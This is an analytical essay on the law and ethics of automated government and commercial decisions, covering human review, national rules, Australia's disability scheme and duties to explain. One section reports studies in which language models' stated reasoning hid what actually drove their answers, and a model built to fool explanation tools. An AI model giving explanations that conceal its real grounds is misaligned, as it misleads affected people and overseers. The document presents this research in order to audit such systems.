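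A program can easily fail that condition. Suppose the rent supplement agency programs its system to accept a late claim if the tenant spent at least 14 of the first 28 days in hospital, and to refuse all others. Denise, who was in hospital from day 5 to day 44, qualifies, but a man who spent those weeks at his dying father's bedside does not. An officer applying the same 14-day guideline could read his letter and make an exception, but the program cannot take the letter into account.

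The agency can avoid this by letting the program accept the clear cases and send the rest to an officer. If 90 of the day's 150 late claims meet the hospital test, officers have 60 left. At 12 minutes each, these take 12 hours, which needs two officers instead of five. The program may accept a few claims that an officer would have refused, which costs the agency money, but an officer still considers a tenant's claim before it is refused.

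How much an agency can automate in this way depends on the question. OPC's examples of judgement include deciding whether someone has appropriate qualifications, has made reasonable efforts or is a "fit and proper person". An agency could list the degrees that count as appropriate and leave only unusual ones to staff. Fitness is much harder to turn into a list. Alan Bond's fitness to hold a broadcasting licence depended on how the Tribunal judged his conduct, so a program that checked his criminal record would not have settled the matter.

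OPC tells agencies to get advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a law that automates judgements of this kind, and warns them that Senate committees will look for fettering. Parliament can still pass such a law, and if the law requires fixed criteria, a person affected will find it harder to argue that the criteria are unlawful.

### Discretion, technology or effect

Under Germany's general rule, section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, an authority has been able since 2017 to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion over the outcome. The authority must also have no latitude in judging whether the legal conditions are met, so it probably could not leave a question like Bond's fitness to a machine.

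Under a separate rule, German tax offices may assess a return entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at it. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a designated free text field. Australia's home-care algorithm ignores what assessors type in such fields. The German approach is better because a person who knows of an unusual fact can have an official look at the case without first having to persuade anyone.

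France limits automated decisions by the type of algorithm used. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let agencies base more decisions about individuals on algorithms alone. The Council upheld the law because of its safeguards, including a ban on using sensitive data in this way. It added that the agency must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. An agency therefore cannot rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation.

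Under Article 22 of the GDPR, whether a decision may be left to a machine depends on its effect on the person. The table below applies each test separately, although German and French agencies must also comply with the GDPR.

| Automated decision | Germany's section 35a | French ruling | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A formula refuses a rent supplement because the rent is too low | Allowed if legislation permits it | Allowed with safeguards | Needs an exception, such as a law with safeguards |
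| Fixed rules refuse all late claims unless the tenant's employer went bankrupt | Not allowed | Allowed with safeguards | Needs an exception |
| A model that rewrites its own rules refuses late claims | Not allowed | Not allowed | Needs an exception |
| A formula refuses a €2 refund on a library card | Allowed if legislation permits it | Allowed with safeguards | Allowed, because the effect is too small |

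The German test addresses the fettering problem best, but a government can satisfy it by abolishing the discretion. Australia's home-care algorithm could pass for that reason. The test also offers little protection against calculation errors like Robodebt's, because whether someone owes a debt is mostly a matter of calculation.

The French ban covers only systems that revise their own rules while in use. Developers usually train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next version, so the ban does not apply to most models. The duty to explain the result is probably the bigger obstacle for deep learning and language models, however often they are updated.

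Article 22 has the widest reach, since it covers companies as well as agencies and applies even to simple formulas. But how much a decision affects someone doesn't show whether a machine is suited to make it. A pension calculation greatly affects the pensioner, yet few people would want an official to do it by hand.

### Britain's new permission

Until 5 February 2026, British law followed Article 22 and allowed significant, solely automated decisions only under the exceptions for contract, law and explicit consent. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 removed that restriction for most data. An employer can now rely on its legitimate interest in shortlisting quickly to let software reject applicants, provided the applicants' interests don't outweigh its own. The employer must also provide the safeguards in Article 22C, such as a way to contest the decision.

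The Act excludes one legal basis for such decisions, "recognised legitimate interests", which lets an organisation process data for listed purposes, including crime prevention, without weighing its interests against the individual's. Ministers can also make regulations that specify when human involvement counts as meaningful. They could use this power to clarify the ICO's criteria or to accept a weaker check.

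Supporters of the change can point out that the old rule encouraged token human checks. Opponents can object that people now have to protect themselves by contesting decisions. In the earlier example, software rejected 800 applicants, 30 of them strong. If 2 per cent of the 800 contest the result, a person looks at 16 applications. Unless strong candidates complain more often than others, those 16 will include, on average, fewer than one of the 30.

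A stricter rule remains for sensitive data such as health records. Under Article 22B, an organisation may not base a significant automated decision even partly on such data unless it meets one of two conditions:

- The person has explicitly consented to the processing of all the personal data on which the decision is based.
- The decision is necessary for a contract, or a law requires or authorises it, and the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

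An agency with a clear statute may well meet the second condition. Most employers would struggle to meet it, and an applicant's consent is doubtful if they fear being rejected for refusing.

If Denise lived in Britain, her hospital letter would bring her claim under Article 22B. A tenant who claimed late because his phone broke would get only the ordinary safeguards, though his case might need as much judgement as hers. The rule could also lead an agency to try to avoid it by having its program ignore medical evidence. The program would then refuse Denise for being 21 days late, and Article 22B would not apply. Equality law might still help her if her illness counted as a disability.

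### The European Commission's proposal

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22, as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. The article now begins with a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The rewrite would replace this opening with a rule that organisations may make such decisions only under the three existing exceptions. This change matters less than it appears to, because the EU's Court of Justice already treats the article as a prohibition.

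The more important change concerns contracts. Regulators have read "necessary" strictly, so a lender may be unable to claim that it needs software to assess an application if its staff could do it. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision. The draft preamble adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

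This would help online lenders and insurers much more than public agencies, which usually rely on a law instead of a contract. The EU would still be stricter than Britain, because a company would have to fit one of the three exceptions. Even under the new wording, an employer would find it hard to argue that rejecting 800 applicants was necessary for contracts with them.

The proposal is separate from the amendment that postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal before it can take effect, and the original Article 22 still applies.

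### Australia's disability scheme

Australia, by contrast, now has a law that explicitly lets software make some discretionary decisions. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, and had 774,456 participants in March 2026. On 19 August, Parliament passed a bill to slow the growth of the scheme's costs, and the bill's provisions on automation took effect on 27 August.

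The agency that runs the scheme handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the government's official commentary on the bill. At one minute per claim and six hours of claims work a day, the agency would need more than 1,800 officers to process them all by hand. Computers already process many of the claims, so the law in part gives clear authority for an existing practice.

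The agency's chief executive may now automate decisions under four sections of the scheme's main statute. Three cover claims and payments, including whether a claim is valid and how much the agency can pay. The fourth covers what goes into participants' plans under the older planning system, and the government intends to use it to sort supports into groups.

The minister can add other sections by regulation, but Parliament can veto these additions. If a section involves judgement, the minister must first be satisfied that automating decisions under it is appropriate. The government is already considering automated checks of applicants' age and residence.

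### How the disability law automates judgement

The law applies special rules when a program exercises discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms "a state of mind". The last phrase can apply to a program because statutes often require an official to be "satisfied" of something before acting, and the law treats whatever the program does as the chief executive's own action.

The chief executive must first write a "standard operating procedure instrument", a public document that lists circumstances and the outcome that must always follow from each. A program must be able to establish objectively whether each circumstance exists. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that circumstances A to D might always lead to yes and E to H always to no, while a human decides anything else. For example, a program could approve cheap equipment that is on an approved list and consistent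 with the person's plan.

The deadline for payment claims shows how this could work. Since 1 December 2026, participants have had 90 days to claim after receiving a service. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing on the original bill, describes an exception for late claims in exceptional circumstances. A computer can work out that a claim made after 97 days is late. If the participant was in intensive care for most of that time, an official should judge whether the circumstances are exceptional.

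The law leaves it to the chief executive to decide which circumstances always lead to the same answer. Under a cautious instrument, every late claim with an explanation would go to an official. A carelessly written one might list "more than 90 days, no hospital record" as a reason to refuse, which would rule out the person whose carer had died. Both lists use objective facts, but a fact that a computer can easily check may not be enough to settle the question.

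### The case against the disability law

Brennan and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the automation of discretion is "unprecedented in Australian law". The explicit wording may be new, but the 2001 social security provision already authorised computer decisions in broad terms. That provision was less careful than the disability law in that it didn't require anyone to publish criteria first.

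Under one proposal, software should not generally exercise discretion, make evaluative judgements or form a state of mind unless this clearly benefits the person. This would prevent a program from refusing a late claim from a participant whose carer had died, but it is too broad to apply whenever an official must be "satisfied" of something. The disability statute requires the chief executive to be satisfied that a claim arrived in time, yet checking this only involves comparing two dates, which requires no human judgement.

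Brennan and colleagues' criticism of the minister's power is stronger. In theory, the minister could allow every decision in the scheme to be automated, including how much support a person gets. The government says it left planning decisions off the original list because it had not yet worked out how the systems would operate. Brennan and colleagues reply that Parliament can't judge whether a decision is suitable for automation until the government can show that the system works. A veto gives Parliament some control, but approving a specific system in a statute would require the government to make its case first.

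They are particularly worried about I-CAN, a tool for assessing support needs. Under the plan announced in 2025, staff would interview the participant but could not change the budget the tool produced. They could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. Aged care has a very similar arrangement. The new planning system starts in April 2027, and *What the 2026 NDIS law changes mean and what happens next* (2026), a guide by People with Disability Australia, says important details are still undecided.

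The power to correct mistakes is also badly designed. If a program's decision is not "correct or preferable", the chief executive can replace it and backdate the new one, but cannot delegate this power to staff. If only one in 10,000 daily claims needed correcting, the head of a large agency would have to correct 66 a day. It is sensible to make one person responsible for switching on the automation, but if the same person must fix each error, many will probably wait or go uncorrected. People still keep any existing right to an ordinary review.

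A person may also gain little from showing that the agency broke the new rules. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could lawfully do, and notices must disclose that a computer acted. But breaking either rule does not by itself make a decision invalid. The government argues that if it did, a single administrative slip could cast doubt on thousands of payments. That concern is fair for payments but much less convincing for refusals.

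### What the amendments changed

The government agreed to several changes while the bill was before Parliament. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) lists those of 1 July. The chief executive must publish a proposed instrument at least seven days before making it, and an independent reviewer will examine the bill's effects in 2029. Seven days gives a disability organisation very little time to find a missing exception, especially as the chief executive has no duty to respond.

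The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes a useful protection against another Robodebt, though it includes nothing specifically about automation. Under the Senate's amendments of 18 August, the agency must now tell participants why it thinks they owe money, give them 28 days to respond and explain any decision to recover the debt.

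Neither list includes a right to have a person make the decision. The human involvement that the government emphasises comes from the instrument, under which a case goes to an official if it matches none of the listed circumstances. Whether a person decides a participant's case therefore depends on how the chief executive writes the list of circumstances.

Parliament can't veto that list. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026), a highly critical article, reports that Senator David Pocock asked whether independent experts would be able to check the algorithms. The minister replied that the rules would be published. Publishing the rules would let a lawyer spot a bad one, but it wouldn't show whether the program applied them correctly.

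### The case for a human decision

A moral question behind these laws is whether people should have a right to a human decision even when a machine would do the job well. Supporters usually appeal to dignity, the chance to be heard, and mercy.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a dilapidated house, because the person has a point of view. On this account, a fair procedure lets people explain themselves to someone who must take the explanation seriously. The man who missed the deadline because his father was dying wants the money, but he may also want an official to acknowledge that he wasn't careless.

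Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, those who judge should also be liable to judgement. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried too, and knows roughly what prison would mean. A machine can't be in that position, however accurate it is. This argument from equality is strongest for criminal punishment. It is weaker for decisions about a rent supplement, since a well-paid official may not know what losing $124 a fortnight is like either.

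Mercy means treating someone less harshly than the rules allow. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down mandatory death sentences for murder, partly because they left no room to consider the individual's character and circumstances. The Court was objecting to a fixed rule, not to a computer. A machine could learn from past cases to predict when judges would be merciful, but it would also learn whom they tended to favour.

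Some arguments for human decisions have weakened as AI has improved. Brennan and colleagues contend that AI systems, however sophisticated, can rarely assess individual circumstances with nuance. This is true of a points formula, but a current language model can read a person's letter about their circumstances, recognise why it matters and ask a sensible question about it. An agency would have to test whether the model then gives the letter the right weight. If it does, supporters of human decisions have to argue that an accountable person should decide, which doesn't depend on what the software can do.

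### Aziz Huq's reply

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to have a human decide. He concludes that none of four possible grounds justifies it: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the need for individual treatment, or harm to others. He would limit machines to tasks that predictive tools can perform and give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

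In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. Among people it gives a 70 per cent chance of repaying a loan, about 70 per cent should repay. Huq uses the term more broadly, to include due process, privacy and equality. The broader meaning is essential because statistical calibration guarantees little. If 60 of 100 late claims deserve acceptance, a model that gives every claimant a 60 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but it gives Denise the same chance whether or not her claim deserves acceptance.

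The record of human decision-makers supports his scepticism. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 per cent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 per cent. The cases surely differed, but hardly enough to explain that gap. A Colombian applicant assigned to the first judge gets a human decision, and perhaps a hearing, but has very little chance of persuading that judge.

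Machines can also do better on average. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used data on New York arrests to simulate bail decisions made by an algorithm. They estimated that it could reduce the number of defendants in jail by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. Many of those defendants would presumably rather be released by a machine than jailed after a hearing before a judge. But this was a simulation, and bail suits a machine unusually well because the main legal question is a prediction. Deciding whether someone's circumstances are special requires a judgement that no later event will prove right or wrong.

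### What each side has to show

Suppose officers get 150 of 1,000 late claims wrong and a program gets 100 wrong. Anyone who insists that an officer decide every claim has to justify 50 more errors. They could argue that a hearing is worth the extra errors, but only if claimants actually get one, and an officer with 2.4 minutes per file can't listen to anybody. In that office, a right to a human decision would lead to more mistakes without giving claimants much of the respect meant to justify them.

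The program's supporters have to look at who the 100 are. If 60 of them had a reason that the criteria didn't cover, the program will fail people like them every time, whereas another officer might have accepted some of their claims. A lower total doesn't answer their complaint, but letting people with an unusual reason go straight to an officer might. If the officer corrected 40 of those 60 decisions without adding new errors, the total would fall from 100 errors to 60, fewer than either the program or the officers would make alone.

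The agency could test this fairly cheaply by giving 200 old late claims to both the program and its ordinary officers, who would have their normal amount of time. Experienced reviewers would then judge the decisions without knowing whether the program or an officer had made them. The reviewers will disagree about some claims, because the law leaves room for judgement. The accuracy argument for using a machine is weakest for those claims, because they have no agreed answer.

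## What must people be told, and can the decision be explained?

The man who claimed late because his father was dying can ask for an officer only if he knows that a program refused him. He can argue his case only if he knows why. Laws on automated decisions contain three separate duties to inform people, and an organisation can meet one of them without meeting the others. For Denise's claim, they would look like this:

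| Duty | What Denise would read |
|---|---|
| Notice that a system is used | "We use a computer program to assess claims." |
| General account of how it works | "The program accepts a late claim if you spent at least 14 of the first 28 days in hospital." |
| Reasons for the individual outcome | "We refused your claim because it was 21 days late and we found no record of a hospital stay." |

She can learn only from the reasons that the hospital's letter never reached her file. The general account is useful earlier, because she would have known from it to attach the letter. The notice gives her no grounds to challenge the decision, but without it she might not think to ask for more. Asylum applicants in Britain don't get even a notice when the Home Office uses AI to summarise their interviews. A privacy policy or a public register of systems can supply the notice and the general account, but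 not the reasons for an individual decision.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, named in court papers as CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because a credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice of the European Union's decision in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is now the leading judgment on what a company must tell someone in her position.

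CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told her little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this was not enough. The company added nothing. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK already had all the information she was entitled to, so she went back to court.

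The Vienna court that heard this case appointed an expert, who thought CK needed:

- the personal data that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. She had reason to check, because the information the company had given her showed a very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her not creditworthy enough for a bill of €10 a month.

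The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. It reasoned that people can't effectively use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons for it. They must be able to tell which of their data the company used and how those data led to the result. The complexity of the calculations doesn't excuse the company from this duty. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how the result it told CK about could differ from the one that led to her being refused the contract.

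Giving someone the formula or a description of every step does not meet this duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. Most people would learn nothing from a formula with 200 terms, even if it were perfectly accurate. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation.

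The CJEU held that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law rules out an Austrian law that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. A court might, for example, let the company keep its exact weights secret but make it tell CK that her address had lowered her score.

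This compromise is sensible, but a short, readable explanation is harder to verify than a formula. CK had already received an account that didn't fit the facts, and she must rely on a regulator or judge to check any new one. The judgment also came more than five years after she won in the federal court, and such a long delay makes the right of little use to someone who needs a phone.

The right to this explanation applies to decisions under Article 22. Since the SCHUFA ruling, these can include a score that someone else relies on heavily. The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people about such decisions and explain their logic in general terms, without waiting for a request.

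### The Houston teachers

In 2011 the public school district in Houston, Texas, licensed a similarly secret system, called EVAAS, from the software company SAS Institute. According to Courthouse News, it compared the test results of each teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Education Week (2017) reports that such "value-added" measures made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations until 2016, and that the district could dismiss teachers because of them. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that SAS refused to give even the district a copy of the algorithm.

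The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014, arguing that the secrecy denied them due process, the constitutional guarantee of a fair procedure before the state takes away something like a protected job. In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, Judge Smith (2017) allowed this claim to go to trial but rejected the teachers' other constitutional arguments, including that the scores were too unreliable for the district to use at all. A method can therefore be rational enough for an employer to adopt and still be unlawful as grounds for dismissal if the employee can't check the result.

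The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the system than any teacher would get. The district accepted that mistakes could happen, but it would not promptly correct one even if a teacher found it, because a correction meant rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could change other teachers' scores.

Smith wrote that if a secret method is incompatible with due process, the court should strike down the policy of relying on it and leave the secret protected. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. Under the CJEU's solution, a judge inspects the secret instead. Smith's approach suits public bodies better, because a school district chooses its supplier and can make disclosure a condition of the contract, whereas CK had no say in which credit agency her phone company used.

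The case settled in October 2017, so no trial decided whether Houston had violated anyone's rights. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they could not verify. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended such dismissals in practice, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

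The GDPR's right to an explanation rarely helps people when an official genuinely reviews the machine's output. Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers many of those cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system in a listed use, such as hiring or credit, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. An applicant rejected by a recruiter who carefully weighed a score would qualify, as would the 800 applicants rejected by the software.

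It is less clear when this right takes effect. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed much of the Act, as published by the Council of the European Union (2026), neither changes the article nor lists it among the postponed parts. But it does postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Until then, a company can argue that it has no high-risk system to explain. So the right is formally in force but will probably have little practical effect for another year.

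The Act applies to high-risk systems already in use on that date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that buys a scoring system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged may therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. The Act probably doesn't cover rules-based systems like Robodebt's, so the article wouldn't help there either.

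### California's notices

From 1 January 2027, companies in California that use automated technology for significant decisions must follow new rules on notice and access, as the California Privacy Protection Agency announced in *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules are in its *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) and don't bind government agencies.

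Before using the technology, a company must state its specific purpose and explain in plain language which categories of personal information affect the output and how it uses the output to decide. Unless an exception to the opt-out applies, it must also describe what happens to people who opt out. A person who wants an explanation of their own result must request it. The company must then explain the logic well enough for the person to understand how the technology processed their information to produce the output. It must also explain how it used the output, including whether other factors affected the decision and what any human did.

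This comes close to what CK won, and the agency's *Notice of Modifications to Proposed Text* (2025) lists her case among the materials the agency relied on. But a Californian company may leave trade secrets out of its answer, and the regulations don't require it to show them to a regulator or judge first, so CK's original problem could recur.

The agency also dropped a requirement, in an earlier draft, to notify people after an adverse decision. It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it wanted to simplify the rules for businesses, and that people will still learn of their rights from the notice they get beforehand. But a rejected applicant will have to remember that notice from weeks earlier. The job will usually be filled by the time the company has to answer a request, because it has 45 days to do so and can take another 45, according to the National Law Review.

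The agency estimates that the rules will apply to 5,233 companies, or 10 per cent of the businesses it regulates. The rules cover only decisions made without real human involvement. In the hiring example, the recruiter rejected 195 applicants, so those applicants could not ask how the software had scored them, even if a low score had weighed heavily against them.

### Reasons for refusing credit

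American lenders have had to give reasons since the 1970s, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the federal rules on equal credit opportunity, a lender must notify an unsuccessful applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. This "adverse action notice" must state the specific main reasons for the refusal or say that the applicant can ask for them. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

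The reasons can still lack detail. A lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", because it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. But if the lender used a credit report, a separate statute requires it to name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy and can dispute any errors in it.

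| Law | Who can get reasons? | What must the reasons cover? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as read in CK's case | People subject to solely automated decisions, on request | The procedure and principles applied to their data | A short explanation is hard to verify |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People significantly affected by decisions based on high-risk AI, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
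| US credit rules | Anyone refused credit | The specific main reasons | The lender need not say how a factor counted |
| California's regulations | People subject to significant decisions without real human involvement, on request | The logic, the outcome and how the company used the output | The company may leave out trade secrets |

The American duty to explain credit decisions is the oldest and simplest of these, and the only one that applies regardless of how much a machine contributed. Applicants therefore don't have to prove that software was involved to get an explanation.

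### Which factor mattered most?

All these laws leave open how to turn a calculation into reasons. Suppose a lender grants credit if 2 × income − 3 × debt is at least 40, with both amounts in thousands of euros. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 60 − 30 = 30, so the lender refuses her.

A feature-importance explanation ranks the inputs by how much they contributed to the result. To do this, it needs something to compare the applicant with. The American commentary accepts two comparisons, one with the average of all applicants and one with the average of those who only just passed. Here are both, with invented averages:

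| Comparison group | Average income | Average debt | Average score | Effect of her income | Effect of her debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 40 | 8 | 56 | −20 | −6 |
| Applicants who just passed | 32 | 8 | 40 | −4 | −6 |

Each effect is the weight in the formula times the difference between her figure and the group's. Her income is 10 below the average for all applicants, so its effect is 2 × −10 = −20. In the first comparison, the effects add up to the 26 points between her score and the average, and income is the main reason for the refusal. In the second, they add up to 10 points and debt is the main reason, so the lender could honestly send either answer.

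More complicated models need more elaborate methods. One popular tool, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order, records how much each changes the result, and averages the changes. Suppose another lender refuses people only if they have both a low income and a high debt. Neither alone leads to a refusal, so whichever is added second accounts for the whole change, and after averaging each is assigned half. This is a fair way to divide responsibility for the refusal, but the applicant can't tell from "half" that fixing either problem would have been enough.

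Explanation tools can also mislead. For *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a model to classify defendants by race alone but behave differently on the artificial cases these tools use to probe a model. The tools then pointed to harmless factors instead of race. An honest lender has no reason to do this, but a regulator who accepts a tool's ranking of factors as proof of fairness is relying on the honesty of whoever built the model.

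### What would have changed the result?

A counterfactual explanation doesn't require choosing a comparison group. The applicant would have got the loan with an income of 35 (70 − 30 = 40) or a debt of about 6.7 (60 − 20 = 40). Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed this method for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), partly because a company can use it without revealing its model. It also gives people a goal, but reaching it doesn't guarantee a loan, because the lender may have raised its threshold by the time the applicant has paid off €3,300.

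Both statements about her are true, but neither shows that the data are correct. Suppose the lender's records still include a €5,000 loan that she has repaid, so her real debt is 5. Her correct score is 45, and she should have got the credit. If the lender tells her only that an income of 35 would have been enough, she will conclude that she earns too little. If it tells her that a debt of 6.7 would have been enough, she will see at once that something is wrong. Her chance of finding the error therefore depends on which statement the lender sends. She would find it either way if the letter also listed the figures used, an income of 30 and a debt of 10.

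The statements also don't show that the rule is fair. Suppose a second lender uses the same formula but subtracts 10 points from anyone living in a particular district. A resident with an income of 35 and a debt of 10 scores 30. The lender can truthfully write that an income of 40, or a debt of about 6.7, would have changed the result. It can leave out that living across the street, outside the district, would also have raised the score to 40 and secured the loan.

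A complete list of counterfactuals would reveal the penalty, but with dozens of inputs it would be as hard to read as the formula. A better rule would require the lender to give one or two counterfactuals that the applicant could act on and to list every input it used, so that the resident would at least learn that her address had counted.

### Do explanations help people find errors?

Most experiments have tested people who use a machine's advice. Explanations seem to help these people mainly by making an answer easy to verify, which more detail doesn't necessarily do. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with help from a model. Participants who saw exactly how the model weighted each feature were worse than the others at noticing when it made a large mistake about an unusual flat,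 apparently because they had too much information to take in. This supports the CJEU's view that a formula is a poor explanation, at least for people without training.

A wrong explanation can do harm even when the advice is right. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues found this in *Don't Be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people. Participants who saw incorrect explanations for the AI's correct advice picked up faulty reasoning and did worse at the task afterwards without the AI. An officer who reads such explanations every day could learn the wrong lessons about which claims to accept.

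Unlike these participants, the person affected knows her own life. She can tell that she repaid a loan two years ago without judging whether the model is sensible. The best evidence on this comes from a 2012 study by America's Federal Trade Commission, in which 1,001 people reviewed their credit reports with help from researchers. About 26 per cent found at least one error that might matter. The credit agencies changed the reports of 21 per cent after disputes, and 13 per cent got a different credit score. They could find errors without knowing how the score worked, but they had to see the data, and some probably needed the researchers' help.

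### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a fluent letter of reasons for any decision, including one it drafted itself, but those reasons may not describe what produced the decision. In 2025, researchers directly tested whether they do.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. In the rest, the reasoning gave other grounds for the hinted answer. If a caseworker's note in Denise's file called her "difficult", a refusal could depend on that note without the written reasoning mentioning it.

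*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), by another Anthropic team, traced the calculations inside a model. When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the 1, which is a correct way to add but not the one it had used.

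These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may explain their decisions more accurately. An agency can test the one it uses. If the letter gives a missing date on the hospital's note as the reason for refusal, staff can add the date and run the claim again. If the result is still a refusal, the date wasn't decisive. They can also remove the word "difficult" and see whether the result changes. Because a language model's answers can vary between runs, staff should run each version several times. For example, 18 refusals in 20 runs with the word and 3 in 20 without it would be strong evidence that the word mattered, even if the letter didn't mention it.

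### Human reasons can be rationalisations too

Officials also give reasons that don't match what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why they chose it. The judge who sentenced Loomis was sure that the COMPAS score had made no difference, but he had no better way of knowing than the shoppers did.

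Zerilli, Knott and colleagues used this kind of evidence in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) to argue that people apply a double standard to machines. We accept an official's stated reasons without examining their brain, so it seems unfair to demand a full account of a model's inner workings.

They are right about many disputes. When Denise appeals, a tribunal mainly wants to know whether the stated reasons are good. If the stated reason is that she sent no hospital note, and she did send one, the refusal is wrong even if something else caused it. Reasons written by a language model can serve this purpose as well as an official's, provided the agency has to stand by them.

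But when the complaint is about discrimination or an irrelevant fact, the real cause of the decision matters, and a plausible justification can hide it. A human official can be questioned under oath. An agency can test a machine by giving it the same claim again with one fact changed to see whether the decision changes, whereas an official would remember the first version. Because this test is possible, it is reasonable to ask more of machines here. The agency can run it long after the decision if it has kept the claim, the version of the model and its instructions, but not if it has kept only the decision letter.

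### An explanation someone can use

In Houston, Judge Smith asked whether teachers had enough detail about the evidence against them to show that it was wrong. That is a better standard than whether people understand the system, because someone can understand a system perfectly well and still have nothing to argue with. Applied to the rent supplement, it might produce this letter:

> You claimed on day 49, but the limit is day 28. Our program searched the two documents you uploaded for a hospital stay and found none. It would have accepted your claim if it had found a stay of at least 14 days within the limit. It did not check for any other reason for lateness. No officer has read your claim.

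Each sentence of the letter gives the reader something to dispute. Denise uploaded three documents, so she knows that one went missing. The man whose father was dying learns that the program never considered his reason, which is his best argument. A lawyer can see that the agency has replaced "special circumstances" with a hospital test, and can ask whether the law allows it. The letter contains no formula and is less than 80 words.

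An agency that uses written rules can generate such letters automatically, because it already has every fact in them. Generating them is much harder with a model that has learned its own patterns. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin advises organisations to use models that people can read. She argues that for data in tables, such as incomes and debts, simple models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. Her advice fits credit and benefit formulas well, but it helps less with a three-page letter about a family illness, which no simple model can assess. If an agency uses a language model to read that letter, it should at least quote the passages the model relied on, so that the letter's writer can see what it missed.

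## Can a person get an automated decision changed?

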